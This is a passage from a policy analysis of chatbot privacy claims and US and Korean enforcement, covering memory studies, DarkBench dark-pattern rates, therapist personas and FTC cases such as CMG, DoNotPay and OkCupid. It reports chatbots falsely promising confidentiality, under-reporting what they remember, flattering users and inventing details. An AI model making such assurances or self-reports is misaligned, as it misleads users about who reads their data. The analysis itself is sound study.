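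A chatbot can use whatever the company's software puts in its prompt, such as saved memories, and some can search the company's help pages. Chatbots normally cannot inspect server logs, see which chats the company has sent to reviewers or check whether a deleted conversation is gone.

Even a chatbot's answers about its own memory can be incomplete. For *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) invented two users with unusual personal details that a chatbot would be unlikely to guess. They told these details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, then questioned the chatbots in new conversations. On average, the memory that users could see contained about 20% fewer kinds of detail than the chatbots had stored. Indirect questions could bring out health information that direct ones did not. After the researchers had deleted everything they could, all five chatbots still revealed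 something. A chatbot's reply to "What do you know about me?" therefore can't be relied on as a full list, and its statement that it has forgotten something does not prove that it has.

A chatbot answers questions about privacy better when it is given the relevant document, though it still makes mistakes. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) tested an AI assistant that answered people's questions about privacy policies. Sixty of its 368 answers (16%) had problems. Twelve answers repeated the policies' marketing-like language and added reassuring conclusions, and five contained invented details. One of those five recommended a service that complied less well with privacy rules. Most answers had no such problems, so a company could make its chatbot much more useful for privacy questions by giving it the current policy. The user would still be relying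 on the company's own description of its practices. One person Cao and colleagues interviewed about empathetic chatbots wanted independent proof that companies delete conversations as promised, which no chatbot can give.

### False statements and true ones in a misleading voice

Suppose the user with diabetes asks a chatbot whether anyone else will read what she has written. If it replies, "No, this stays between us," and the company's terms allow employees to read chats, the statement is false. If it replies, "You can tell me anything, and I'll never gossip about you to your friends," it has said nothing false about the company, but it has answered a question about access as a discreet friend would, and she may still believe that no one else will read her messages.

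If a chatbot makes a false promise about privacy, correcting the words is enough. If its statement is true but misleading, the company would have to add the missing fact, that its staff may read the chat, or stop the chatbot from answering such questions in character. Anyone can show that a promise is false by comparing it with the company's terms, but showing that a true statement is deceptive requires evidence of what reasonable users would take it to mean.

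The word "I" can mislead even in an otherwise accurate reply. "I'll delete that" may correctly predict what will happen to a saved memory, but it suggests that the chatbot controls the data, when the company does. The coding instructions in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) treat a chatbot's promise to keep information private as a misrepresentation of its abilities, because the chatbot cannot be expected to follow through. On this view, the promise is misleading even if the company keeps the conversation private.

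Data ownership is even harder to follow when a chatbot runs on another company's website. More than 10,000 sites use chatbot plugins from outside suppliers, according to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*. If a pharmacy's chatbot writes "We keep your information safe," "we" might mean the pharmacy, the plugin's supplier or the model's developer, and all three may receive what the customer types.

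Joshi and colleagues list 37 dark patterns that could occur in chatbots, including "false assurances of privacy." They compiled the list mainly from earlier research on other technologies, so it does not show how often chatbots give such assurances. They count a pattern whether or not anyone intended it. Their definition is broader than Luguri and Strahilevitz's, which requires a designer to act knowingly, but it suits software whose exact words nobody chose in advance.

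### How often models act like a person or a friend

The best-known measurement of conversational dark patterns, those that work through what a chatbot says, is a set of test prompts. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, sent 660 prompts to 14 models and collected one reply to each. The prompts tried to provoke six kinds of behavior:

- brand bias, or favoring the developer's own products
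- user retention, or fostering a sense of friendship
- sycophancy, or bending the truth to agree with the user
- anthropomorphization, or presenting the model as a person
- harmful generation
- "sneaking", or changing the meaning of a text while editing it

Three language models judged each reply. As a check, three people labeled 1,680 of the replies. On the two categories most relevant here, anthropomorphization and user retention, each model agreed with the human labels on 81% to 91% of replies.

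On average, 35% of replies to the anthropomorphization prompts presented the model as a person or as having a person's traits. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. User retention was more common, averaging 77% and ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Meta's Llama 3 70B.

These rates do not apply to ordinary conversations, because the prompts invited the behavior. In one user-retention prompt, a person with nobody to talk to after a terrible day writes that they "could really use a friend right now". A kind reply can easily count as fostering friendship, and people will disagree about whether it is manipulative. The anthropomorphization prompts are more relevant to self-reports. In one, the user asks the model whether it considers itself an empathetic person, so a "yes" is a claim about what the model is.

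*DarkBench+* (Liu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly 40 models with new prompts in Chinese and English. The table compares the two tests, using the English results from *DarkBench+*.

| Models | Anthropomorphization, DarkBench | Anthropomorphization, DarkBench+ | User retention, DarkBench | User retention, DarkBench+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models tested | 35% | 2% | 77% | 75% |
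| GPT-4o | 33% | 0% | 84% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 0% | 97% | 65% |

Differences in prompts and judges probably account for much of the fall in the average, which would otherwise suggest that models almost stopped presenting themselves as people within a year. They must account for most of the fall in the last row, where Llama 3 70B's score dropped from 60% to zero. Meta released that model for anyone to download, so both teams should have tested the same one.

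For user retention, by contrast, the two models included in both tests scored lower in the newer one, but the average hardly changed, so the other models must have scored high. Newer models may be more likely to act as friends than older ones, although the newer test also covered many more developers.

Neither test had a category for claims about privacy. Both also used models directly, without the system prompts that give commercial chatbots their personas, and Kran and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test those prompts systematically. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes more generally that researchers almost never test the chat interfaces people actually use. Both tests cover only models from 2025 or earlier. A test of privacy claims would be easier to score than either one, since judges could compare each answer with the company's published terms.

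### What people notice and whom they blame

A misleading reply does less harm if users recognize it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had 34 frequent chatbot users, all under 30, read 11 short scenarios. Each scenario had two possible replies, one containing a dark pattern and one neutral. The researchers asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, without telling participants that one contained a dark pattern.

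Participants were good at spotting replies that broke an obvious social rule. Thirty-one noticed a chatbot that turned a role-play with a 14-year-old sexual, 31 noticed unrequested product recommendations, and 29 noticed a chatbot posing as a licensed mental health counselor. Only 17 noticed excessive flattery, and 15 noticed that the chatbot had used source material without disclosing its origin. Some accepted praise as ordinary politeness, and others paid little attention to how the chatbot replied as long as it answered the question.

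These figures probably overstate what people notice in daily life, where nobody asks them whether a reply is deceptive or shows them a neutral version for comparison. The study also had no scenario in which a chatbot promised confidentiality. In two scenarios that concerned privacy, the chatbot either suddenly asked intimate questions or drew personal conclusions from earlier messages. Participants objected that it was "snooping" or knew "too much detail". In both, the user could see that the chatbot was seeking or using personal information. A promise to keep a secret instead makes a conversation feel more private, and users may question it as little as they would a compliment.

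Some people like personalized replies even when they recognize the profiling in them. Of the 29 participants counted as recognizing the profiling, eight still preferred the reply that contained it.

When the chatbot posed as a counselor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight blamed the model and two blamed the user. When it supported an answer with apparently invented references, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. People seem to hold the company responsible for the role a chatbot plays and the model responsible for its mistakes. They could see a false promise of confidentiality as part of the role or as a mistake. One participant thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area", which matters because companies rely on disclaimers when critics accuse their chatbots of making false promises.

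### Therapist personas and confidentiality

The word "therapist" suggests a duty of confidentiality more strongly than "assistant" or "friend" does, because human therapists have that duty by law. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, points out that the laws that protect what patients tell licensed clinicians do not cover chatbots. Participants differed widely in how much they knew about companies' data practices, and those who knew more were not reliably more careful. Those who tried to protect themselves had only the controls the company offered.

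Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio let people create and share chatbot characters, some of which present themselves as therapists. In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and about 20 other groups asked state officials and the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to investigate both companies. The groups said therapist characters claimed to hold professional licenses and told users their conversations were confidential, while the companies' terms allowed them to use the conversations for purposes such as training AI.

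Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation into the same two companies that August and formally demanded information from them. Paxton likewise said that the chatbots promise confidentiality while the companies, under their terms, log conversations and use them for targeted advertising and product development. Opening an investigation does not prove these allegations.

Meta replied that it labels its AI characters clearly and tells people the characters are not licensed professionals. Character.AI said that every chat carries a reminder that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. It adds further warnings to characters with words such as "therapist" or "doctor" in their names.

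These replies answer the complaint about licenses better than the one about confidentiality. A user can know that her "therapist" is fictional and still believe that nobody else will read what she tells it, just as she might write to an imaginary friend in a private diary. Labeling the character as not a real person may even strengthen that belief, as an "AI" label can. The warning that everything the character says is fiction covers its promises, but users would have to apply it to a statement about their real data while talking about their real problems. A direct notice such as "The company stores this chat and may use it to train AI" would leave users less to work out.

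The companies have a stronger argument that they did not make the promise themselves. A member of the public may have written the character's description, and the model generated the sentence, so employees may not have approved or even seen it. But a company can test how therapist characters answer questions about confidentiality and instruct the model to drop the role when a user asks one. Joshi and colleagues observe that some platforms show dark patterns that others do not, which suggests that such decisions affect whether these patterns appear.

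### What the FTC has said and asked

Before these complaints, FTC staff had warned companies in a 2023 blog post against exploiting "unearned human trust". They wrote that personal pronouns and emojis could lead people to trust a chatbot more, and to think that it understood them and was on their side. They were concerned about companies using this trust to steer people, "deliberately or not", into harmful decisions about matters such as money, health or housing.

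In the second post, *Succor Borne Every Minute* (2024), FTC attorney Michael Atleson gave more specific advice. He told companies not to misrepresent what their services are, reminding them that "therapy bots aren't licensed psychologists", and to be honest about how they collect and use the personal information people reveal to such bots. A therapist character that falsely promises confidentiality would go against both pieces of advice. Atleson also said that companies should label paid content in a chat and that a bot should not plead with a customer who wants to end a subscription.

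Staff posts like these explain how the agency's lawyers read the law, but they do not bind companies or the Commission. In March 2025, under new leadership, the FTC removed several years of posts from the business blog where both had appeared. The two posts are now better read as a record of staff views than as current guidance. The FTC Act, which they interpreted, still prohibits deceptive and unfair practices.

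The FTC's new leadership began a study of AI companions in September 2025. The agency sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Character.AI's developer, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer questions, including how it makes money from companions, processes users' messages and tests for harm. The agency can require such reports without accusing a company of breaking the law.

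In its order, the FTC asked companies for their statements about how they collect, use, store and transfer personal information, including statements "made or delivered through" the companions themselves. It also asked for statements about characters presented as licensed professionals, and for a representative sample of chatbot outputs on each subject. Finally, it asked for the system prompts of the 25 most popular characters in each age group. With these answers, the agency could compare a character's instructions, its statements to users about their data and the company's policy.

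The order implies that a company may have to answer for what its chatbot says, but it does not decide when the company is liable. The public may also wait years for the findings. The FTC ordered similar reports from social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its conclusions in September 2024. The FTC will report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so readers may learn how common it is for chatbots to promise confidentiality, but not which companies' chatbots do so.

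## When a product's name is itself a deceptive claim

If a chatbot promises to keep a secret, the company can say that the model wrote the sentence and no employee approved it. It cannot say this about the product's name, which its staff chose and every customer sees. The harder question is what the company claims by using that name.

### The FTC's test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business conduct. Since 1984, the FTC has treated a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably under the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices or conduct.

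A representation can be express or implied. "We never sell your data" is an express claim, which anyone can compare with what the company does. An implied claim is one that people infer from wording, images or context. Product names mostly make implied claims, because two or three words seldom state a complete fact. Either kind of claim only has to be *likely* to mislead, so the FTC does not need to show that a customer believed it.

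The reference to reasonable consumers protects companies from far-fetched readings. For example, a customer who concluded from the name "Copilot" that the software could land a plane would have no case. It is harder to say whether a customer could reasonably conclude that an "assistant" is discreet, since human assistants usually are.

Materiality limits what a company has to get right. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026), who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, gives the example of a car buyer, who needs to know the full price but not how the engine works. By the same reasoning, the user with diabetes does not need to know how ChatGPT retrieves a memory. She does need to know who can read her diagnosis, because that may affect what she types.

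Deception is also easier to establish than unfairness in that the FTC does not have to weigh the injury against the benefits to consumers, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy*. A company that misled people about personalization could not defend itself by showing that they liked the results.

An accurate privacy policy does not necessarily correct a misleading name. Courts have held that a correct paragraph further down the page does not cure a misleading headline, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). A product's name is as prominent as a headline, and most users never reach the privacy policy.

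### What Cox Media Group sold as "Active Listening"

In 2026 the FTC applied this test to "Active Listening", a service whose name describes something people do. Cox Media Group (CMG), which owns local television and radio stations and sells advertising services to small and medium-sized businesses in the same areas, began offering it to those businesses in 2023. A smaller firm, MindSift, supplied the service for CMG to sell as its own.

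According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, CMG told businesses that smart devices overheard consumers' conversations, that AI picked out the relevant ones, and that the businesses could then advertise to those consumers in real time. By this account, a plumber could reach households whose phones had just picked up talk of a leaking pipe. CMG anticipated the reaction on its website: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." It asked customers, "Where do you want us to listen?" and offered territories with a radius of 10 or 20 miles.

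A phone that responds to "Hey Siri" does have to monitor sound to detect the phrase. CMG's website called this "always listening" and then claimed that advertisers could use what the phone picked up. The word "listening" makes that step look smaller than it is, because a person who listens for their name also hears the rest of the conversation and can repeat it. A device can detect a phrase without sending the conversation to anyone.

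CMG coached its employees to answer customers who doubted that the service could do this by naming Alexa, Google, Samsung and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable among "570 different data sources". Employees also told customers that voice made up 40% to 50% of the behavior the service drew on.

According to the FTC, no smart device sent voice data to the service, and no AI analyzed conversations. CMG was reselling lists of email addresses at a large markup. The lists came from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, and contained people whom the brokers presumed to have certain interests or characteristics. A business that asked for people within ten miles of Orlando would get names from all over the country, with only a fraction of them nearby.

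### How the name entered the complaint

In a single count, the FTC alleged that CMG had falsely represented, "including through the use of the service name", that the service used voice data from smart devices, that the people concerned had consented, and that the lists covered only the areas the customer wanted.

Under those words, a product's name is one of the ways a company makes factual claims. CMG could not have assumed that correcting its brochures while keeping the name would solve the problem. But the FTC did not bring a separate count about the name, and the name cannot plausibly have conveyed all three claims, because "Active Listening" suggests that something is listening but nothing about consent or Orlando.

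Even the claim about listening depended on the surrounding sales material. Outside advertising, "active listening" means paying close attention to a speaker, and a survey company could use the name to promise attentive interviewers. On its website and in presentations, CMG told customers which meaning it intended. Because CMG made the same false claims explicitly in those materials, the FTC never had to show that the name alone would have misled anyone.

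### What the settlement requires and what it leaves open

The FTC announced settlements in May 2026 with CMG, MindSift and a third company, 1010 Digital Works. CMG must pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, and the FTC will use the $930,000 to compensate CMG's customers. The agency also charged the two smaller firms with supplying the means of deception. According to *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026), on the law blog Advertising Law Updates, they had written sales copy for CMG and drafted its answers to skeptical customers. PPC Land (2026) reports that the commissioners finalized the orders on August 26 by a 2–0 vote.

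The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars CMG for 20 years from misrepresenting its advertising services "expressly or by implication". The ban covers the services' features, their use of voice data, consumers' consent to that use, and geographic targeting. It does not mention names, but a new name that falsely implied the use of voice data would violate it, and each violation can cost up to $53,088. CMG must also keep any evidence that contradicts its claims for five years after it last makes them, including any survey showing that customers misunderstood a name.

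The case is a weaker precedent for consumer chatbots than the wording about the name suggests. CMG deceived its business customers, who paid for a service they did not get. It collected no voice data, so it did not record the kitchen conversations it claimed to hear.

CMG also neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and no court examined them. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" a company has broken the law, which is a lower standard than proof. The phrase about the service name is therefore an allegation that two commissioners approved. It shows how they read Section 5, but another company could dispute that reading in court.

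CMG claimed to collect more data than it did because it was selling surveillance. The concern with a name like "assistant" is the opposite, that it makes a company's use of data seem more limited than it is. Section 5 covers both, but they require different proof. The FTC could compare CMG's explicit sales claims with a list of email addresses. With "assistant", it would first have to show that users infer anything about data use from the word, which researchers have seldom measured.

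Names that describe how a product handles data, such as "Incognito chat", are closer to "Active Listening". A complaint about "Incognito chat" could start from the meaning of "incognito", although the company could point out that the mode does keep a conversation out of the visible history.

### Clicking through terms is not opting in

Some of CMG's potential customers asked whether the service was legal. CMG answered that consumers had "opted in". It cited the terms of service that people must accept before using an app or a new device, but acknowledged in its pitch that "you may not realize it".

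In the news release announcing the settlements, the FTC rejected CMG's reasoning, which treated assent as consent. It said that clicking through mandatory terms is not opt-in consent "for such an invasive service" or for the use of voice data from inside people's homes. It added that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have violated Section 5.

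The statement is clear but has little legal force. It appeared in a news release, which binds nobody, whereas a final consent order binds the company that signed it. The commissioners had voted on the complaints and settlements, not on the release. The CMG complaint does not contain the statement. It refers to "purported consent buried in the terms of service" and alleges that CMG did not obtain consent, but the FTC did not have to decide whether a click could ever be enough, because CMG had collected no voice data and nobody could have consented to collection that never happened. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* is more formal than the release, but even it carries a warning that it is not an official interpretation of the complaint or the order.

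Companies would still be unwise to ignore the consent element. Advertising Law Updates calls it "incidental but instructive" and draws from it the general rule that more invasive collection requires more specific and conspicuous consent. That is a sensible prediction of how the current FTC would approach a real listening service, but it goes somewhat beyond the agency's release, which concerns one extreme case and gives no measure of invasiveness.

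A chatbot company could answer that its users know they are sending it a message, whereas a family talking over dinner does not know that a phone is collecting the conversation for advertisers. This is a good defense of collecting the messages. It is less convincing for later uses such as human review or ad personalization, which users do not see and may have accepted only by clicking through terms.

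### DoNotPay's "robot lawyer"

The FTC had already acted against a humanlike description in the case of DoNotPay, which promoted its online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the agency alleged that the service did not live up to the claim that it could substitute for a human lawyer's expertise. According to the agency, DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed at a lawyer's level when it drafted documents and gave advice, and had not hired or retained attorneys to check the quality of its legal features.

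The FTC (2025) approved the final order 5–0 on January 16, 2025. The order requires DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company may not advertise again that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence, such as good test results, to support the claim.

The FTC challenged an implication about the service's competence. Lawyers also have a duty of confidentiality, and because people tend to infer duties from a role, subscribers may have expected the same of the software. But the order concerns how well the service performs, not what DoNotPay did with the legal problems its customers typed in.

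Competence is the easier implication to police because it can be measured. In another case that Mufarrige describes, a company called Workado advertised a tool that detected AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy, though it had measured 53.2% in its own tests on non-academic writing. Once the FTC had both numbers, it had little left to interpret. A claim of confidentiality is also easy to check, by finding out whether the company lets employees read chats. It is harder to show that a word such as "lawyer" or "assistant" makes such a claim in the first place.

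Neither case involved consumers misled by a humanlike name about their own data. DoNotPay's claim to consumers was about skill, while CMG made its claim about data to businesses that were buying access to other people's data. Where the FTC has acted over consumers' own data, as with the dating site OkCupid, it could rely on a privacy promise that it accused the company of breaking.

### Whether privacy is material

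Even if the FTC could prove that "assistant" leads reasonable users to expect confidentiality, it would still have to show that the mistake was material. In the March 2026 speech, Mufarrige argued that materiality is harder to show for privacy than for price. He was giving his own views, not the Commission's, but his bureau investigates these cases.

Mufarrige argues that privacy is often a "secondary characteristic" of a product. People choose mainly by primary characteristics such as price and function, and may not consider privacy when they buy. If so, a privacy claim is less likely to change their choice, and therefore less likely to be material. For example, someone comparing two chatbots may look at the quality of their answers and the monthly fee without considering how long each company keeps a conversation. Mufarrige cites economic research in which consumers gave up personal information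 for little compensation, or would pay very little to prevent its collection.

Mufarrige acknowledged that some companies advertise privacy as a core feature, which would make a false claim about it material in the ordinary way. He also cited law professor James Cooper's observation that it is unclear whether people who trade away their privacy have made an informed decision or lack information. He asked for evidence of when privacy representations affect consumers. That is a fair request, because regulators can easily assume that everyone cares about privacy as much as they do.

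Mufarrige's argument is about purchases, but the best reply starts with his own definition of materiality, given in the same speech, as what affects consumers' "choices or conduct". The user with diabetes may have picked ChatGPT for its recipes without thinking about privacy, but she still decides how much to tell it each time she opens it. If she knew that a reviewer might read the conversation, she might leave out the diagnosis, which would change her conduct but not her choice of product. This distinction matters much more for a chatbot than for a car, where the sale is most of the transaction, because a chatbot's customer goes on supplying personal information for years after choosing it.

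The misleading claim can also cause low interest in privacy. People who assume an assistant is discreet have no reason to compare assistants on discretion. If the FTC treated their lack of interest as proof that privacy was immaterial, the most successful implied claims would be the hardest to challenge. The valuations can also change. In the experiment on Facebook data, people put a lower price on their data when sharing was the default.

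This reply shows that a false belief about privacy could change what people do, but not that it usually would. Many users of AI companions already distrust the companies and confide anyway, and an accurate account of human review might not change what they write. Whether the false belief is material probably depends on the subject. Who reads the message is unlikely to matter much for a question about lentils, but is much more likely to matter for one about a diagnosis or a marriage.

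The CMG complaint contains a little evidence on this point. Potential customers asked whether the service was lawful, and the company relied on consumers' consent in its answer, so the claim of consent evidently mattered to some of them. But they were deciding whether it was safe to buy a questionable advertising service, and their caution reveals little about how people weigh claims about their own data.

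### How far an implied claim can reach

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a much broader use of implied claims in its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The statement is about the content of AI systems' answers and does not directly concern personal data, but it relies on the same kind of inference, from how a company presents a product to a promise the company never stated.

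According to PPC Land's account of the statement, AI companies market their systems as tools that try to give the best and most accurate answer they can. The statement cites Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Consumers therefore expect a system to try its best for them, including on medical and financial questions. By this reasoning, if a company secretly trains the system to pursue something else, such as an ideological aim, the gap between the promise and the product can be deceptive. Ordinary errors do not count as deception, because a system can try to be accurate and fail.

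Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that earlier FTC cases about AI mostly concerned what companies claimed their products could do. Here the FTC would compare a general impression of helpfulness with how a company designed its model. That requires a larger inference than reading "Active Listening" as a claim about voice data, and about as large a one as reading "assistant" to mean "loyal to me".

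The proposal also has a political purpose. President Trump had ordered the FTC to explain how Section 5 applies to state laws that require companies to alter AI outputs. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) said Colorado's AI law appears to force companies to do so, and argued that federal law overrides such laws where the two conflict. Many of the objections are about this. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that removing bias from a system deceives its users.

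Other critics dispute the inference itself. Keith Fentonmiller, in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), objects that the FTC has not identified a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. According to PPC Land, the statement does cite a figure showing that more than 90% of users do not check AI answers further. That suggests people rely on the answers, but does not show that they took the companies' marketing as a promise about the model's aims.

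Fentonmiller also argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what its model says, as it protects an editor's. He recalls that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, then its chairman, reasoned that the agency would have had to evaluate the news itself, a task the Constitution leaves to the public. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, similarly object to the government deciding what is true. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) adds that the FTC has misunderstood how companies build these systems and what "accurate" means.

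These objections are strong against a promise of accuracy but much weaker against a promise about data. The FTC can investigate whether employees read users' chats without taking a position on contested history, as it would have to do to judge whether a model's answer about that history is accurate. Fentonmiller himself approves of the DoNotPay case, in which the agency dealt with a claim about the product rather than a point of view. Someone could therefore oppose the July proposal and still consistently want the FTC to act against a name that misleads people about who receives their messages. However, the objection that nobody has identified a deceived consumer applies to both the proposal and action against such a name, and only evidence about what users believe can answer it.

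One part of the proposal would help users if the FTC also applied it to data. It would let a company pursue aims other than accuracy if the company disclosed them clearly and conspicuously. According to PPC Land, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later disappeared into fine print. The further a product departs from what people reasonably expect, the more prominent and lasting the disclosure would have to be. Under that standard, a company that called its chatbot a personal assistant and used the conversations to select advertisements would have to disclose that use prominently. The FTC has not proposed such a rule for chatbots, but PPC Land reports that in August 2026 the same two commissioners authorized a proposed statement that undisclosed personalized pricing is likely to be unfair or deceptive.

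The comment period on the July proposal closed on July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date. Finalizing it would create no new legal duty. A policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, according to the law firm BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026). The FTC would still have to bring a case under Section 5, and the company could ask a court to decide whether calling a product "helpful" promises anything about its aims.

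## When data use goes beyond what people agreed to

A regulator's task is easier when a company breaks a written commitment about how it will handle people's data, because nobody has to work out what a product's name implies. The company may give the data to a new recipient, use it for a new purpose or keep it longer than it promised. It may also enroll people who never knowingly signed up.

### A new recipient: OkCupid's photos

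In September 2014, the head of Clarifai, an image-recognition company, emailed a founder of the dating site OkCupid to ask for large sets of users' photos. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with users' demographic and location information. Clarifai paid nothing, provided no service in return and signed no agreement limiting how it could use the data. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai trained facial-recognition models on the photos.

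OkCupid's privacy policy listed who might receive personal information, including service providers, business partners and other companies in the same group. OkCupid promised to tell users and let them opt out before sharing it with anyone else. The FTC alleged that Clarifai fitted none of the categories and that OkCupid shared users' data with it without telling them or letting them opt out. The agency brought a single count of deception, which required little more than comparing the policy with the transfer.

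A differently worded policy could have defeated that count. If OkCupid had listed "companies developing AI" among the recipients, the policy would have covered the transfer, and the FTC would have needed another argument, such as unfairness. Even a short contract might have let OkCupid call Clarifai a business partner. "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make," Mufarrige said in the FTC's announcement of the settlement. The agency therefore has little to enforce when a company makes few promises.

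The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match concealed the transfer for years. When users asked about Clarifai, OkCupid told them it was false to suggest that it had released their information to the company.

The two companies settled in March 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) bars them for 20 years from misrepresenting how they handle personal data or what their privacy controls do. Match operates about forty-five dating platforms, but the ban covers only OkCupid and any dating service that succeeds it.

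They paid no fine, because the FTC has no authority to impose one for these violations. The FTC also could not win money for users through the lawsuit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the provision the agency relied on does not allow it. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the order lacks the compliance program and the duty to notify users that many earlier privacy orders contained. OkCupid therefore does not have to tell the people in the photos what happened to their images.

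Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos. It told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them. By then it had kept the photos for more than eleven years. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there were or how long anyone had used them.

### A new purpose: Iruda

A company can also go beyond what people agreed to without giving their data to anyone else. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, ran two apps that analyzed people's private messages on KakaoTalk, the country's dominant messaging service, and advised them on their relationships. In December 2020 it released Iruda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old female student. The company had developed it with about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 app users, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. Iruda's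 replies came from a set of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Scatter Lab withdrew Iruda within weeks, after it made offensive remarks and users complained that it was revealing personal details.

Scatter Lab said its users had consented. The apps' privacy policies mentioned developing "new services", and the company treated logging in as agreement to the policies. Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission rejected this argument in April 2021. It asked whether users could have anticipated the use from what the company told them. Someone who submits messages for relationship advice would not expect "new services" to mean that the company would use those messages to build and run a chatbot. The commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $93,000) for this and other violations, such as collecting data from children under 14 without their parents'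 consent.

The phrase "new services" was accurate, since Iruda was one. That would have made a deception case harder to bring, although the FTC could have argued that Scatter Lab misled users by leaving out what it planned. The Korean commission did not have to find a false statement. Almost any future product counts as a new service, so the phrase did not tell users which particular use of their data they were accepting.

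Even well-informed consent from app users could not have covered everyone whose data Scatter Lab used, because each conversation had at least one other participant, who may never have opened the app.

### Changing the terms afterwards

Scatter Lab relied on old terms for a new use of data. A company can instead rewrite its terms, and FTC staff warned in a 2024 blog post that companies that need training data would be tempted to do so quietly. They wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start sharing people's data or using it for AI training, and to tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms.

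FTC staff cited two cases. In 2004 the agency charged Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products, with changing its policy to let it share customers' data and making that change without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it similarly alleged that a genetic testing company had widened the range of companies it could share customers' data with, and had applied the change to data it already held.

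Like other staff posts, this one does not bind the Commission, and its warning covers only changes that are both hidden and retroactive. Anthropic announced its 2025 move to opt-out training and applied it only to new chats and old ones that users resumed, so the criticism of its preset switch has to rest on other grounds.

### Meta AI and advertising

Meta also announced its change openly, notifying users from October 7, 2025, ten weeks before it started using their conversations with Meta AI to personalize content and ads. The company presents a chat as one more signal about a person's interests. It may learn from a chat about hiking that someone likes hiking, "just as we would if you posted a reel" on the subject. But people post reels for others to see, and many chat with an AI because they do not want an audience.

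In *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta's AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and 35 other groups asked the FTC to investigate and to make Meta suspend its plan for AI chatbot advertising. They wanted opt-in consent for adults and a ban on making money from minors' data. Their three legal arguments depend on different evidence.

On deception, they argued that consumers reasonably expect companies not to use conversations with digital assistants for advertising unless they clearly say so. They said a corporate blog post and an email with one short line about the change were not clear enough. By contrast, Christy Harris, Meta's privacy and data-policy manager, told reporters that people already assumed Meta was using their chats this way (Roytburg, 2025, *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*).

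The disagreement is about what users expect, and neither the letter nor Harris's reported remarks included survey evidence to settle it. If Harris is right, the groups' deception case is weak, because people who expect a use of their data are not misled about it. They would not necessarily have consented to that use, though, just as a commuter who expects her train to be late has not agreed to the delay.

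The timing of the disclosure could also matter. The groups say that Meta disclosed that it used conversations for training when it launched its AI assistants in September 2023, but did not mention advertising until October 2025. Meta's announcement leaves unclear whether the new use includes chats from before December 16. If it does, the change would be retroactive, though Meta did announce it.

The groups' second argument was that the practice is unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. This is hard to show because people can avoid the practice by not using Meta AI. WhatsApp users can also stop their AI chats from affecting Facebook and Instagram by leaving WhatsApp out of Accounts Center, Meta's tool for linking accounts. The groups would have to reply that people cannot avoid a use they do not know about, which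 again depends on how many understood the notice.

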